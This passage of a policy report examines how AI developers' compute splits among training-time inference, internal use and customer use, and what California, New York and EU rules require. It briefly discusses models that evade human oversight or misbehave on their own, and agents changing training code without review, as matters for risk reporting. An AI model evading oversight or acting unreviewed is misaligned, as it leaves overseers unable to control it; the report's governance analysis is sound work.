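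Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for signs of the repeated process in public data on many models. Relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, models had shrunk by about 42 per cent a year, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests had fallen by a median factor of about 73 a year. Weighted averages of the same data gave 27 without one outlying group of models and about 32,000 with it. Ruiloba Portilla concluded in August 2026 that the preconditions for the process were in place, but the data could not show whether any company was using it.

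Even the evidence about preconditions is weak evidence of what companies intend, because a company that only wanted to serve customers cheaply would also make its models smaller and cheaper to run. The trends show that the repeated process has become cheaper, so it matters more to find out whether anyone is running it.

### The share of reinforcement learning spent on rollouts

Developers and researchers have measured the share of reinforcement learning that goes to rollouts in several ways. *Seer* (2025) and *History Rhymes* (2025), two papers on making this training faster, report how long each stage takes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the number of computers assigned to each task, and Reflection gives the number of chips. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimates the electricity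 used for the Olmo 3 models.

| Source | Measure | Share for rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Seer | Time, in three production workloads | 63–87% |
| History Rhymes | Time, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% for code, 91% for mathematics |
| History Rhymes | Time, with limits of 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
| Olmo 3 | Computers, for the 32-billion-parameter model | 71% (20 of 28) |
| Olmo 3 | Computers, for the 7-billion-parameter model | 78% (7 of 9) |
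| Beam Model Technical Report | Chips, at the largest scale | 82% (8,576 of 10,496) |
| Morrison and colleagues | Electricity for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's own post-training | 87% |
| Divergent Paths | FLOP | 89% |

Rollouts take most of the resources by every measure, but their exact share depends on which measure is used. To generate each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it can spend more time waiting for them than calculating. *History Rhymes* gives this as one reason that rollouts are slow. Some systems also leave chips idle until the longest answer in a batch is finished. Rollouts can therefore take a larger share of chip time than of FLOP, and a developer could make them look smaller by reporting compute in FLOP.

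Training chips can also sit idle. Those used for Olmo 3 spent about 75 per cent of their time waiting for rollouts. Allowing for this, *Olmo 3* estimates that inference used about 14 times as much compute as training for the smaller model and 5 times as much for the larger. The first figure follows from the number of computers, but the same calculation for the larger model gives 10, and this twofold difference is unexplained even though the developer published its working.

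None of these figures describes a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The share also varies with model size, the task, answer length and the compute needed for grading, so an outsider cannot simply apply an open model's figure to a closed one.

The importance of rollouts also depends on how much reinforcement learning a developer does. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, the final stages, which included reinforcement learning, took 97,000 chip-hours, compared with 1.12 million for the base model. Reflection used far more compute for reinforcement learning. It pre-trained Beam on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or about 135,000 chip-days. Its reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips over four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts. If all the chips ran throughout, that comes to 294,000 chip-days, more than twice as much as pre-training. Ord cites a report that xAI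 used roughly equal amounts of compute for pre-training and reinforcement learning in developing Grok 4.

### What developers disclose about synthetic data

Developers disclose less about synthetic data, and the fullest account covers Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues report that the Allen Institute used about 4.9 million chip-hours to generate data for fine-tuning and to filter problems for reinforcement learning. The final training runs for all the Olmo 3 models took 1.49 million chip-hours. The data generation ran on older and less powerful AMD chips, so the hours are not directly comparable. Data generation produced 675 tonnes of carbon emissions, and the final runs produced 647. The paper calculates both figures from electricity use with the same conversion factors, so producing the data took slightly more electricity than all the final runs together.

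Even this account excludes synthetic data generation from its main finding, that experiments and failed runs made up 82 per cent of the compute. Morrison and colleagues say that most developers report almost none of the compute used for these purposes. For closed models, the public has mainly second-hand reports. Ord, for example, mentions a suggestion that OpenAI used many runs of its o1 model to generate training data for o3.

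Publishing the size of a synthetic data set would help only a little, because it would give D, the number of tokens the developer kept, while the compute also depends on k and on the size of the generator. Two developers could each publish a data set of a trillion tokens, one after generating two trillion tokens and the other after generating a hundred trillion, and the rejected answers would not appear in either data set.

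### Why this compute is hard to see

When a developer serves customers, people outside the company receive the output, pay for it and notice if the service slows down. During training, the developer stores the output of inference and then uses it in a training run, so no customer receives it or pays for it. A developer that rents its chips does pay a cloud provider, but the provider bills for the use of the machines, regardless of what they compute.

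Overseers can learn little from the machines themselves about whether a developer is generating training data or serving customers. Morrison and colleagues describe the system that generated Olmo 3's rollouts as "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". Reflection generated Beam's rollouts with SGLang, an open-source program that companies also use to serve models to customers. A developer could serve customers during the day and generate synthetic data at night on the same chips, without changing the software.

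Several jobs can also share a rack of machines. Reflection assigned 16 of the 18 computers in each rack to its main job and kept two in reserve, which ran less important work until the main job needed them. A meter on the whole rack would have combined these uses, and a record of what one computer was running could have been out of date within hours.

Developers can generate data at a different site from the one where they train the model. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on Nvidia chips in Texas and generated synthetic data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer. An overseer monitoring every chip in the Texas cluster would not have seen that data being generated.

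Reinforcement learning is somewhat easier to recognise than synthetic data generation because the model keeps changing, and the training chips have to send its new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts. Beam's parameters take up about a terabyte in their original format, and Reflection's system copied them directly from the training machines' memory, often passing them between inference machines. A cloud provider that measures network traffic might notice such transfers. A model that generates synthetic data can keep the same parameters for weeks, as a model serving customers does.

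Outsiders cannot tell from the finished model how much inference was used in training either, since a high score could come from better data, a larger model or more attempts. If the developer does not release the model, outsiders do not even have the score. Ord warns that companies could use inference during training to make their best models much more capable without anyone outside knowing.

### Where training ends and inference begins

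A report that covers inference during training needs a rule for which computations to include. The usual examples of such inference are rollouts and synthetic data, where one model produces text and another learns from it. But other models contribute to training without producing text for the trained model to imitate.

Grading is the most common case of inference used in training. When Reflection trained Beam, a separate judge model reviewed some of the attempts that had passed automated tests and could overrule the pass. The judge's parameters stayed fixed, so under a narrow definition of training it was only running inference. But each pass it overruled changed the reward and therefore what Beam learned.

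A report that leaves out graders could greatly understate the compute used in training. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a small model that learns to suggest ideas for solving problems. To test whether an idea is useful, a second model tries to solve the problem with it, and a judge checks the answers. In a typical training step of 413 seconds, generating ideas took 18 seconds, attempting the problems took 300, judging the answers took 85 and updating the small model took 10. A report that covered only the text the small model learned from would include 18 seconds of inference and leave out 385.

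Some reinforcement learning uses a reference model to calculate how likely it would have been to generate the same text as each rollout, and the update uses those probabilities. The reference model generates no text itself. It runs a forward pass with no backward pass, so its work resembles inference at the hardware level. But the update also begins with a forward pass, which everyone counts as training, so a forward pass can't be classified as training or inference by the type of computation alone.

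A developer does not train on rejected attempts, but it needs them to select the better ones. If it keeps one of every k attempts, a report that left out the rest would count only 1/k of the compute used for generation. *sGPO* similarly uses attempts to select problems. AlphaGo Zero's 400-game matches resemble an ordinary evaluation, but they were part of training because their results decided which version would generate the next games.

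One workable rule is to include inference in this category if its output enters a training run automatically, as text, a score or a choice of what to train on. This would cover graders, reference models, rejected attempts and AlphaGo Zero's matches. It would exclude a benchmark that researchers consult before deciding what to try next, which belongs with experiments. The rule will become harder to apply as AI agents make more of those decisions. If an agent reads the benchmark result and starts the next training run itself, the evaluation changes category even though the computation is the same. Developers could report automated evaluations on a separate line to address this.

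## Compute a developer spends running its own models internally

An AI agent that rewrites training code can influence the next model without producing any of its training data. The agent uses only forward passes to read the existing code, write a change and submit it. This compute is not training, because no parameters change while the agent works, and it is not inference during training, because the next model does not learn from the agent's text. It is not external use either, because no customer requests or pays for the code.

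It is therefore internal use, which also covers work outside research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, gives human resources and legal departments as examples. A single project can include both internal use and training. If an agent writes a program that uses a model to score documents, writing the program is internal use, but running it to choose training data is inference during training.

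*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) defines internal use more narrowly, as the use of unreleased models and of released models that the developer runs in-house with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. This suits a report on risk because it leaves out what the public already has. A compute report needs the broader definition, since an engineer's coding session takes the same compute whether or not customers can use the model.

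### Ord's argument about lost transparency

Ord's warning that companies could improve their best models unseen concerned inference during training, but it applies to internal use with little change. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer can make its AI more capable by running more inference inside the company.
2. It can do this without releasing a model.
3. Legal duties and public knowledge depend largely on release.
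4. Therefore, a developer's best models can improve without anyone outside knowing.

If the conclusion is right, policymakers could not try the strongest models before their release or tell whether progress was speeding up, so they would struggle to know whether they needed emergency measures. The release of such a model would also be more of a shock.

### Whether internal inference raises capability

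A developer can get more from a model by letting it compute for longer on each task. Ord cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude. A developer can give its own researchers settings that would be too expensive to sell, so outsiders may underestimate what the company can do even with a model it has released. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that knowing how a developer allocates its inference would help outsiders predict the capabilities of its internal models.

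The other way is to have models do research that improves their successors. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from the companies. In May 2025, for example, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models. Pistillo quotes the company's statement that the agent had made its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models AlphaEvolve runs on.

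Anthropic has reported that its staff became four times as productive, on average, with its model Mythos Preview. Research may not speed up as much, because researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The report therefore supports only a weak form of the first premise, that developers now use internal inference for a good deal of research work. How much faster models improve as a result is unsettled.

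### Six weeks of Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview shows that a developer can use a stronger model for some time before announcing it. According to Delaney and colleagues, an early version was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic then gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help.

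How long a developer has a model before releasing it varies. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before release. For GPT-5, the only public evidence is that METR, an outside evaluator, had access for three weeks before release, and OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer. Pistillo cites a METR report covering February and March 2026, which estimated that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

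Developers have a strong reason to release models, since customers help pay for the chips. But Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. The second premise therefore holds, though commercial pressure has so far kept most gaps between internal use and release to months rather than years.

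### What California and New York require

Ord's third premise is only partly true in the United States. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from frontier developers. The law applies to a company that has started training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, even if the company never releases the model.

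The main public document, the transparency report, is still tied to a model's release. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, a developer must publish the report when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so six weeks of use by the company's own engineers would not count as deployment.

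SB 53 places separate duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million for their internal use of models. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control.

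The public does not see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an annual report on safety incidents, but the report does not have to describe internal use. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments made before the bill passed removed internal-use risk assessments from its disclosure requirements.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies further weaknesses in SB 53. The law requires a company's framework to explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but does not define the word. It also does not specify which changes to a model require an update between summaries, and it gives the state no independent way to verify the summaries. The California Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change three of the law's definitions.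 Those definitions determine which models and developers the law covers, so the review need not address the meaning of "extensively" or "deploy".

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. A few differences matter for internal use. Under the bill text published by the New York State Senate (2026), a developer needs the state's agreement to use a schedule other than every three months. The office that receives the summaries, which is inside the Department of Financial Services, may share them with other parts of government, which SB 53 does not expressly allow. The office can also make rules and might be able to use that power to ask for more detail,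 though nobody has yet tested its limits.

Mythos Preview shows how much a three-month reporting cycle can miss. If its developer had sent a regular summary on 23 February, the day before the model became available internally, the next one would have been due in late May, more than six weeks after the public announcement. The developer could have updated the state sooner, but the schedule would not have required it.

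### How far the EU's rules reach

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. A developer planning a large run may therefore have to give notice before the run is finished, and long before release. Ord overlooks this duty in saying that the Act's compute threshold leads to oversight only when a developer places a model on the EU market.

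The duty falls on a model's "provider", which the Act defines by reference to placing a model on the market or putting a system into service. A company that intended to keep a model in-house forever could argue that it was not a provider. The notice also concerns training compute, so the Commission would not learn from it how much the company later ran the model, or for what.

Whether the rest of the Act covers internal deployment is unsettled, and Pistillo examines both sides. The strongest argument for coverage starts with how the Act defines putting an AI system into service. The Act applies to companies that do this, and the definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The Act applies to general-purpose models only once they are on the market, but Recital 97, part of its explanatory preamble, treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system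 and puts that system into service. A research agent is normally a system with a model inside it, because it needs access to code, tools and chips. On this reading, giving the agent to staff in an EU office would bring the model under the Act.

The same recital also gives developers an argument against coverage, because it exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a coding agent fits this description, though a regulator could reply that an agent writing the code for the next commercial model is essential to a product.

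The Act also exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at developing products. On this reading, training a model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would probably be exempt, but using a general-purpose model to improve the company's next product would not be. This reading is sensible, but the Act does not define scientific research, and the analogy with chemicals law is Pistillo's own.

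Geography adds to the uncertainty. The Act might apply even when a US developer's American staff use an agent on American chips, if the agent's output is used in the EU, for example by colleagues in a European office. Without such a link to the EU, the case for coverage is much weaker.

### The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report must explain how they have used the model and expect to use it, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". They also agree to outline how they intend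 to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

This comes close to Ord's request that companies disclose their current capabilities and near-term plans to improve them. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that the detailed report becomes due when a company places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the main document is the company's general safety framework.

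These duties narrow Ord's conclusion. The public may still not know that a company's best model has improved. Regulators are more likely to find out, but mainly through summaries the company writes, and possibly months late. Ord suggests that the transparency problem may favour rules for whole companies over rules for individual models. California and New York have moved partly in that direction, since their internal-use duties depend on a company's revenue as well as the size of its models.

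### A proposed standard for internal-use reports

None of these rules specifies in detail what a report on internal use should contain. Delaney and colleagues published a standard in April 2026 that is meant to work for California, New York and the EU. It covers models that misbehave on their own and employees or contractors who misuse or steal models. For each threat, the developer gives evidence about means, motive and opportunity. For a misbehaving model, this is evidence about whether it has the skills to cause harm, is inclined to, and would have a chance to despite safeguards.

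Developers would report every quarter and also after certain events. A model is in scope if it poses a higher risk than any the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes bad intentions harder to rule out. If such a model seriously undermines the developer's previous argument that internal use is safe, the developer submits a full new report within 14 days. The quarterly reports cover small changes that add up over time. For Mythos Preview, the 14-day deadline would have been 10 March, four weeks before the announcement.

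The standard includes some compute figures among its evidence of a model's abilities. One compares the compute used for experiments that AI designed and coded with the compute used for experiments by people. Another compares inference spending on models used for AI research with researchers' salaries. A third is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. All of these are optional, but Delaney and colleagues ask developers to explain what they leave out.

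Charnock and colleagues propose a more direct measure, the share of a developer's internal inference that goes to models doing privileged tasks, such as AI research and maintaining important infrastructure. The developer could express it in FLOP, chip-hours or tokens, averaged over the month before publication. Reporting would also be voluntary under their proposal.

| Source of the request | Status in December 2026 | Main content on internal use | Compute for internal use |
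|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In effect | Public framework and confidential risk summaries | No |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign | Description of past and planned uses | No |
| Delaney and colleagues | Proposal | Evidence that internal use is safe | Optional |
| Charnock and colleagues | Proposal | Capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance | Share of internal inference |

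### What regular compute figures could add

Companies already volunteer statistics on their internal use of AI, but few of these statistics cover compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI writes about 90 per cent of the company's code. OpenAI has said its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. Neither statement includes the number of chips used for this work.

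A spending figure would come closer, but it would be hard to interpret. Suppose a company reported that its median researcher used $2,000 of AI a day at the list prices customers would pay. To convert this to tokens, an outsider would need to know which models the researchers used and how much of the text was input, which is usually cheaper than output. At an average of $10 per million tokens, $2,000 buys 200 million tokens, while at $2 it buys 1 billion. Multiplying the median by the number of researchers would not give a reliable total either, because a few people running large teams of agents could use more than everyone else combined.

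A regular report of total internal compute would avoid these problems and show changes that a risk assessment might not. Suppose the invented developer's staff and agents increase their use from 100 billion to 300 billion tokens a day and nothing else changes. Internal use rises from 7 to 19 per cent of the company's compute, but the company's total compute rises by only 14 per cent, which an outsider could easily mistake for growth in sales. If the model and its safeguards are the same as before, the company's risk summary might be almost the same too. The measure proposed by Charnock and colleagues is a share of internal inference, so it could also stay flat while the total tripled, and a report therefore needs to include the total as well as the share.

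*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that a developer may shift compute towards internal inference as AI takes over more research, so such a shift could be a sign of automation. The paper also suggests tracking compute as a percentage of all research spending, since a rise relative to labour could be another sign. Either figure could rise for other reasons, such as more expensive chips or a wasteful new agent. Regulators could treat a sharp increase as a reason to ask questions.

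Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing the figures could reveal a company's research strategy, and that news of a large shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own AI research. They propose sharing sensitive details only with regulators and trusted third parties, which would reduce both risks.

### What compute figures would miss

A developer's internal compute use could stay flat while its agents did far more research. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling fast. Costs for research tasks may fall more slowly, but even a tenfold fall would let a company do ten times as much work with the same compute. Regulators would need measures of what the agents achieve as well as how much compute they use. Delaney and colleagues suggest measuring the share of software tasks in the company's own code that a model can complete.

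A small job can also have a large effect. Suppose one of the invented developer's agents processes 50 million tokens while looking for a better way to train models. With 100 billion active parameters, this takes about 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the company's internal use for the year. If the agent finds a change that cuts the compute needed for pre-training by 10 per cent, the change saves 9×10^23 FLOP, or 90,000 times what the agent used. The agent's work would barely show up in the compute report, and the drop in pre-training compute might look as if the company were slowing down.

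Compute figures do not show how much freedom the agents had, either. The same number of tokens could go to drafting emails or to changing the training code with nobody checking. Delaney and colleagues list information about agents' freedom separately, under opportunity: whether models can change code, how much of their code goes into production without human review, and whether they influence decisions such as how to allocate compute.

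Finally, an agent's own inference can use much less compute than the work it starts. An agent might use a few million tokens to design an experiment and then start a training run that occupies a thousand chips for a week. That run counts as an experiment, so a report on internal use alone would omit it. Of the compute figures that Delaney and colleagues suggest, only the split between experiments designed by people and by AI would capture it. A developer could collect this figure by recording who or what started each job, although it would have to decide how to count a run that an agent proposed and a researcher approved.

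## Compute consumed by outside users of deployed models

Customers' requests leave more records than a developer's internal work, because whoever serves the model needs to know how much to charge. The records are in tokens and money rather than FLOP, and the company that holds them often didn't build the model.

### The records of one request

Suppose a law firm pays to use the invented developer's model, which has 100 billion active parameters. The firm has already asked one question about a contract, and its software now sends a second. The new request contains 20,000 tokens, 16,000 of them repeated from the first request. The model writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning, which the firm may never see, and then a 500-token answer.

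The software sends a secret key with the request, and the developer's server uses it to identify the firm's account. The server can skip most of the work on the repeated tokens because it kept the earlier results in a temporary store called a cache. It returns the answer with a usage record that gives separate counts for input, output, reasoning and cached tokens. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all provide such counts.

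The server may also record a region. Anthropic, for example, lets customers choose between processing in the United States and anywhere. Ansari points out that such records show where a request arrived and where the provider sent it, but do not prove which chips processed it.

Finally, the developer bills the firm. If it charges $5 per million new input tokens, $0.50 per million cached tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and counts reasoning as output, the firm owes 7.8 cents.

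### Who holds the records

| Record | Developer serves the model | Cloud company resells it | User runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Developer | Cloud company | Nobody |
| Input, output and reasoning tokens | Developer and customer | Cloud company and customer | The user, if the software keeps a log |
| Cached tokens | Developer and customer | Cloud company and customer | The user, if the software keeps a log |
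| Region | Developer | Cloud company | The user |
| Bill | Developer and customer | Cloud company and customer | Nobody, apart from bills for electricity or rented chips |

A cloud company that resells a model also collects customers' payments for it. Customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60 per cent of that, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn about a draft of Anthropic's IPO filing. Anthropic warned in the draft that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms.

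Cloud providers can also examine what customers send to the models they host. Google checks images sent to Anthropic's models on its platform for suspected child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filters. An overseer who wanted records of these requests might have to ask Google as well as Anthropic.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published. If another company hosts the model and sells access to it, that company holds the same records a developer would. If a user runs it on rented chips, the cloud provider knows how long the user had the chips. If the user owns the machine, there may be no record anywhere else, and Ansari concludes that overseers would have to resort to controlling the chips. Networks such as Petals and Bittensor spread inference across machines with different owners, so there may be no single operator to ask.

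### How much inference cloud companies resell

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute is used to resell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. By its high estimate, the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers may amount to 25 per cent of OpenAI's own fleet, or about 435,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI's published power figures probably leave out these chips. OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from this service since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, so its accounts no longer give outsiders even an indirect measure of it.

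Epoch AI used revenue to estimate the share of Anthropic's compute that went to inference resold by its cloud partners. Anthropic reportedly paid these partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of resale revenue, a sum reportedly equal to about half of the gross margin on those sales (revenue minus the cost of serving customers). If the gross margin was 40 to 80 per cent, the partners received 20 to 40 per cent of resale revenue, which puts that revenue between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI settled on roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25 per cent of Anthropic's inference revenue. Because most of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to research and training, Epoch AI estimated that resold inference used about 10 per cent of the company's total compute.

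The draft filing suggests that this estimate was too low. Sales through Amazon and Google came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47 per cent of revenue, according to 龙. Reuters calculated that the partners received about $351 million, or about 16 cents of each dollar. Epoch AI had used a similar figure for the partners' payments but assumed that they kept a larger share of sales, even at the bottom of its range. If compute rises in line with revenue, resold inference used closer to 20 per cent of Anthropic's compute than 10 per cent.

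The share could still be smaller than that, because a cloud marketplace can collect payment for a service that Anthropic runs itself. The marketplace channel is not shrinking. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces supplied 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

Revenue is an unreliable way to compare external use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because the two companies account for resale differently, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes. Under its old terms with Microsoft, OpenAI recorded $100 of resold access as $20 of revenue. Anthropic would have recorded the same sale of a Claude model as $100, even if both sales used the same number of chips.

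How closely revenue tracks compute also depends on how customers pay. In 2025 Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026). Usage revenue rises with the number of tokens, but subscribers pay the same fee however many tokens they use. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, notes that the company sells no advertising, so people who use its models for free consume compute but bring in no revenue.

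### What providers already meter

Token counts measure outside users' compute use more directly than revenue does, and providers already collect them. In a September 2026 survey, Ansari assessed twenty ways to govern inference, including six forms of monitoring, against the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Monitoring mechanism | What it records | Status |
|---|---|---|
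| Token accounting | Tokens in each request and answer | In commercial use |
| Workload classification | Which parts of a mixture-of-experts model each request activates | Two to three years away |
| Cache and reasoning accounting | Cached tokens and reasoning tokens | In commercial use |
| Regional monitoring | The region that receives or handles a request | In commercial use |
| Account identity and tracing | The account behind each request | In commercial use |
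| Power and cost monitoring | The energy and cost of each request | Speculative |

Workload classification here means identifying what customers use a model for, which is narrower than telling training from inference. In a mixture-of-experts model, the text affects which parts of the model, called experts, process each token. A log of the experts used could therefore help overseers tell whether customers mainly want code, facts or long chains of reasoning. Servers generate this information whenever they run such a model, but none of the four providers offers it to customers.

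Account tracing is also limited because it links requests to an account, and the provider may not have checked who is behind that account as thoroughly as a bank would.

None of the four providers reports the energy used by individual requests. Data centres have power meters and chips can measure their own power draw, so the missing step is to divide that power among requests. This takes some care because a chip works on many requests at once and draws power even when idle. Prices can't replace energy measurements because they combine electricity with the cost of chips and buildings.

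Ansari rates energy monitoring as "speculative" but also writes that the measurements already exist and only a product decision keeps them out of providers' services. That reasoning better fits the "near-term" category, which covers technology that exists but needs integration. Ansari expects European rules on data-centre energy to create demand for these measurements. An overseer could use them to check token counts, since a request that takes more computation generally uses more energy, even if the extra work isn't billed.

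An overseer could still have reason to distrust the numbers from a product rated "in commercial use", because the ratings assume a provider that follows its documented procedures and reports honestly. Ansari also rated each mechanism against providers that try to defeat it. Of the six forms of monitoring, only account tracing was adequate, and only against a provider with few resources. All six were inadequate against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure, because the state controls the software that produces the records.

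These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the twenty mechanisms and gave the same rating to five. Small differences in the ratings would not change the main point, which is that customers have a reason to check their own bills but cannot check the total that a provider gives to a regulator.

### From tokens to FLOP

Token counts become FLOP through the approximation of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, applied only to tokens that the model actually processed:

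F ≈ 2 × P × (N + R + A)

where P is the number of active parameters, N the new input tokens, R the reasoning tokens and A the tokens in the answer. The law firm's request took about 2 × 10^11 × 6,000, or 1.2×10^15 FLOP. Someone who counted all 22,000 tokens would overestimate this nearly fourfold. Someone who counted only the visible answer would get a twelfth of the right figure.

The bill would also be a poor measure of compute, because new input accounts for two-thirds of the FLOP but only a quarter of the price. Providers tend to charge more for output, which occupies a chip for longer because the model has to generate it one token at a time.

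Cached tokens can change the estimate of how much of a company's compute goes to external use. The invented developer's customers use 1 trillion tokens a day, which would take 7.3×10^25 FLOP a year if the model processed every token afresh. If 70 per cent of those tokens were cached input, the figure would fall to 2.2×10^25, and external use would drop from 72 to 43 per cent of the company's compute. An overseer could not tell which estimate was right from a report that gave only the total number of tokens.

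Outsiders also rarely know P for a closed model. If they knew only that P was between 50 and 400 billion, their highest estimate of FLOP would be eight times their lowest. A provider may offer several models of different sizes, so the overseer needs token counts for each one. Different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, which makes token totals from two companies hard to compare.

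Usage records leave out some computation. To save time, a provider can have a small model draft several tokens and the large model check them together, discarding any that it would not have written. The discarded tokens take compute, but the customer does not see them. Ansari considered accounting for these drafts as a separate mechanism but dropped the idea because no provider offered such accounting and there was little research on it. Many providers also run separate models that check requests and answers for prohibited content.

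A developer could avoid most of these problems by measuring each model's average FLOP per token, including drafts and checks, and giving that figure to a regulator in confidence. The regulator could then multiply it by the number of tokens without learning the model's design in detail.

### Totals and individual requests

A monthly compute total for each model reveals almost nothing about any one user, but records of individual requests can reveal a good deal, even without the text. If a law firm's mergers team starts sending long documents every night, the times and token counts alone might suggest that a deal is close. Logs of which experts a request activated contain no words but could hint at its subject, so they could reveal more than times and token counts, though less than the text.

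Ansari argues that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that the law on query monitoring is less developed than the technology. Usage totals also need some protection, because if a hospital is a model's only customer in a small region, the regional total shows that hospital's usage.

Retention periods are another reason to prefer totals for routine oversight. OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, though some customers can arrange for it to exclude their content from the logs or retain no data at all. Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 days for certain advanced models. A regulator who asked in December for individual requests from the summer would probably find that most had been deleted. A provider can record its total tokens each day and keep that total indefinitely, while still deleting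 the requests on schedule.

### Why overseers would want the figure

Knowing how much compute external users consume helps overseers bound how much a developer could be using for other purposes. If overseers knew only the hypothetical developer's total of 1.02×10^26 FLOP, they could not rule out a training run eleven times the size of the real one. Subtracting external use leaves 2.9×10^25 FLOP, enough for a run about three times the real size. But if the developer overstated external use by 12 per cent, it could conceal as much compute as its entire pre-training run used.

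Another reason is that customers' inference can make up for less training. The laws discussed so far impose duties on models above a training-compute threshold, but a model below the threshold might match one above it by computing for longer on each task. *The Inference Gap*, a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, calls this a "threshold decoupling gap". It also warns that a safety test with a fixed inference budget can miss abilities that appear when a model reasons for longer. A customer who pays for longer reasoning could have a more capable system than the one the developer tested.

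Ruiloba Portilla found that published test scores rose with the number of tokens used at inference and then levelled off, for models released in every half-year examined. The argument would be most worrying if extra inference kept helping without limit. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Newer models also scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most tests their scores levelled off at a higher number of tokens.

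Ruiloba Portilla estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 25 times as much. The token counts quoted in support imply a smaller increase. To reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14.4, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the one to two orders suggested by Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier analysis, so the general finding holds.

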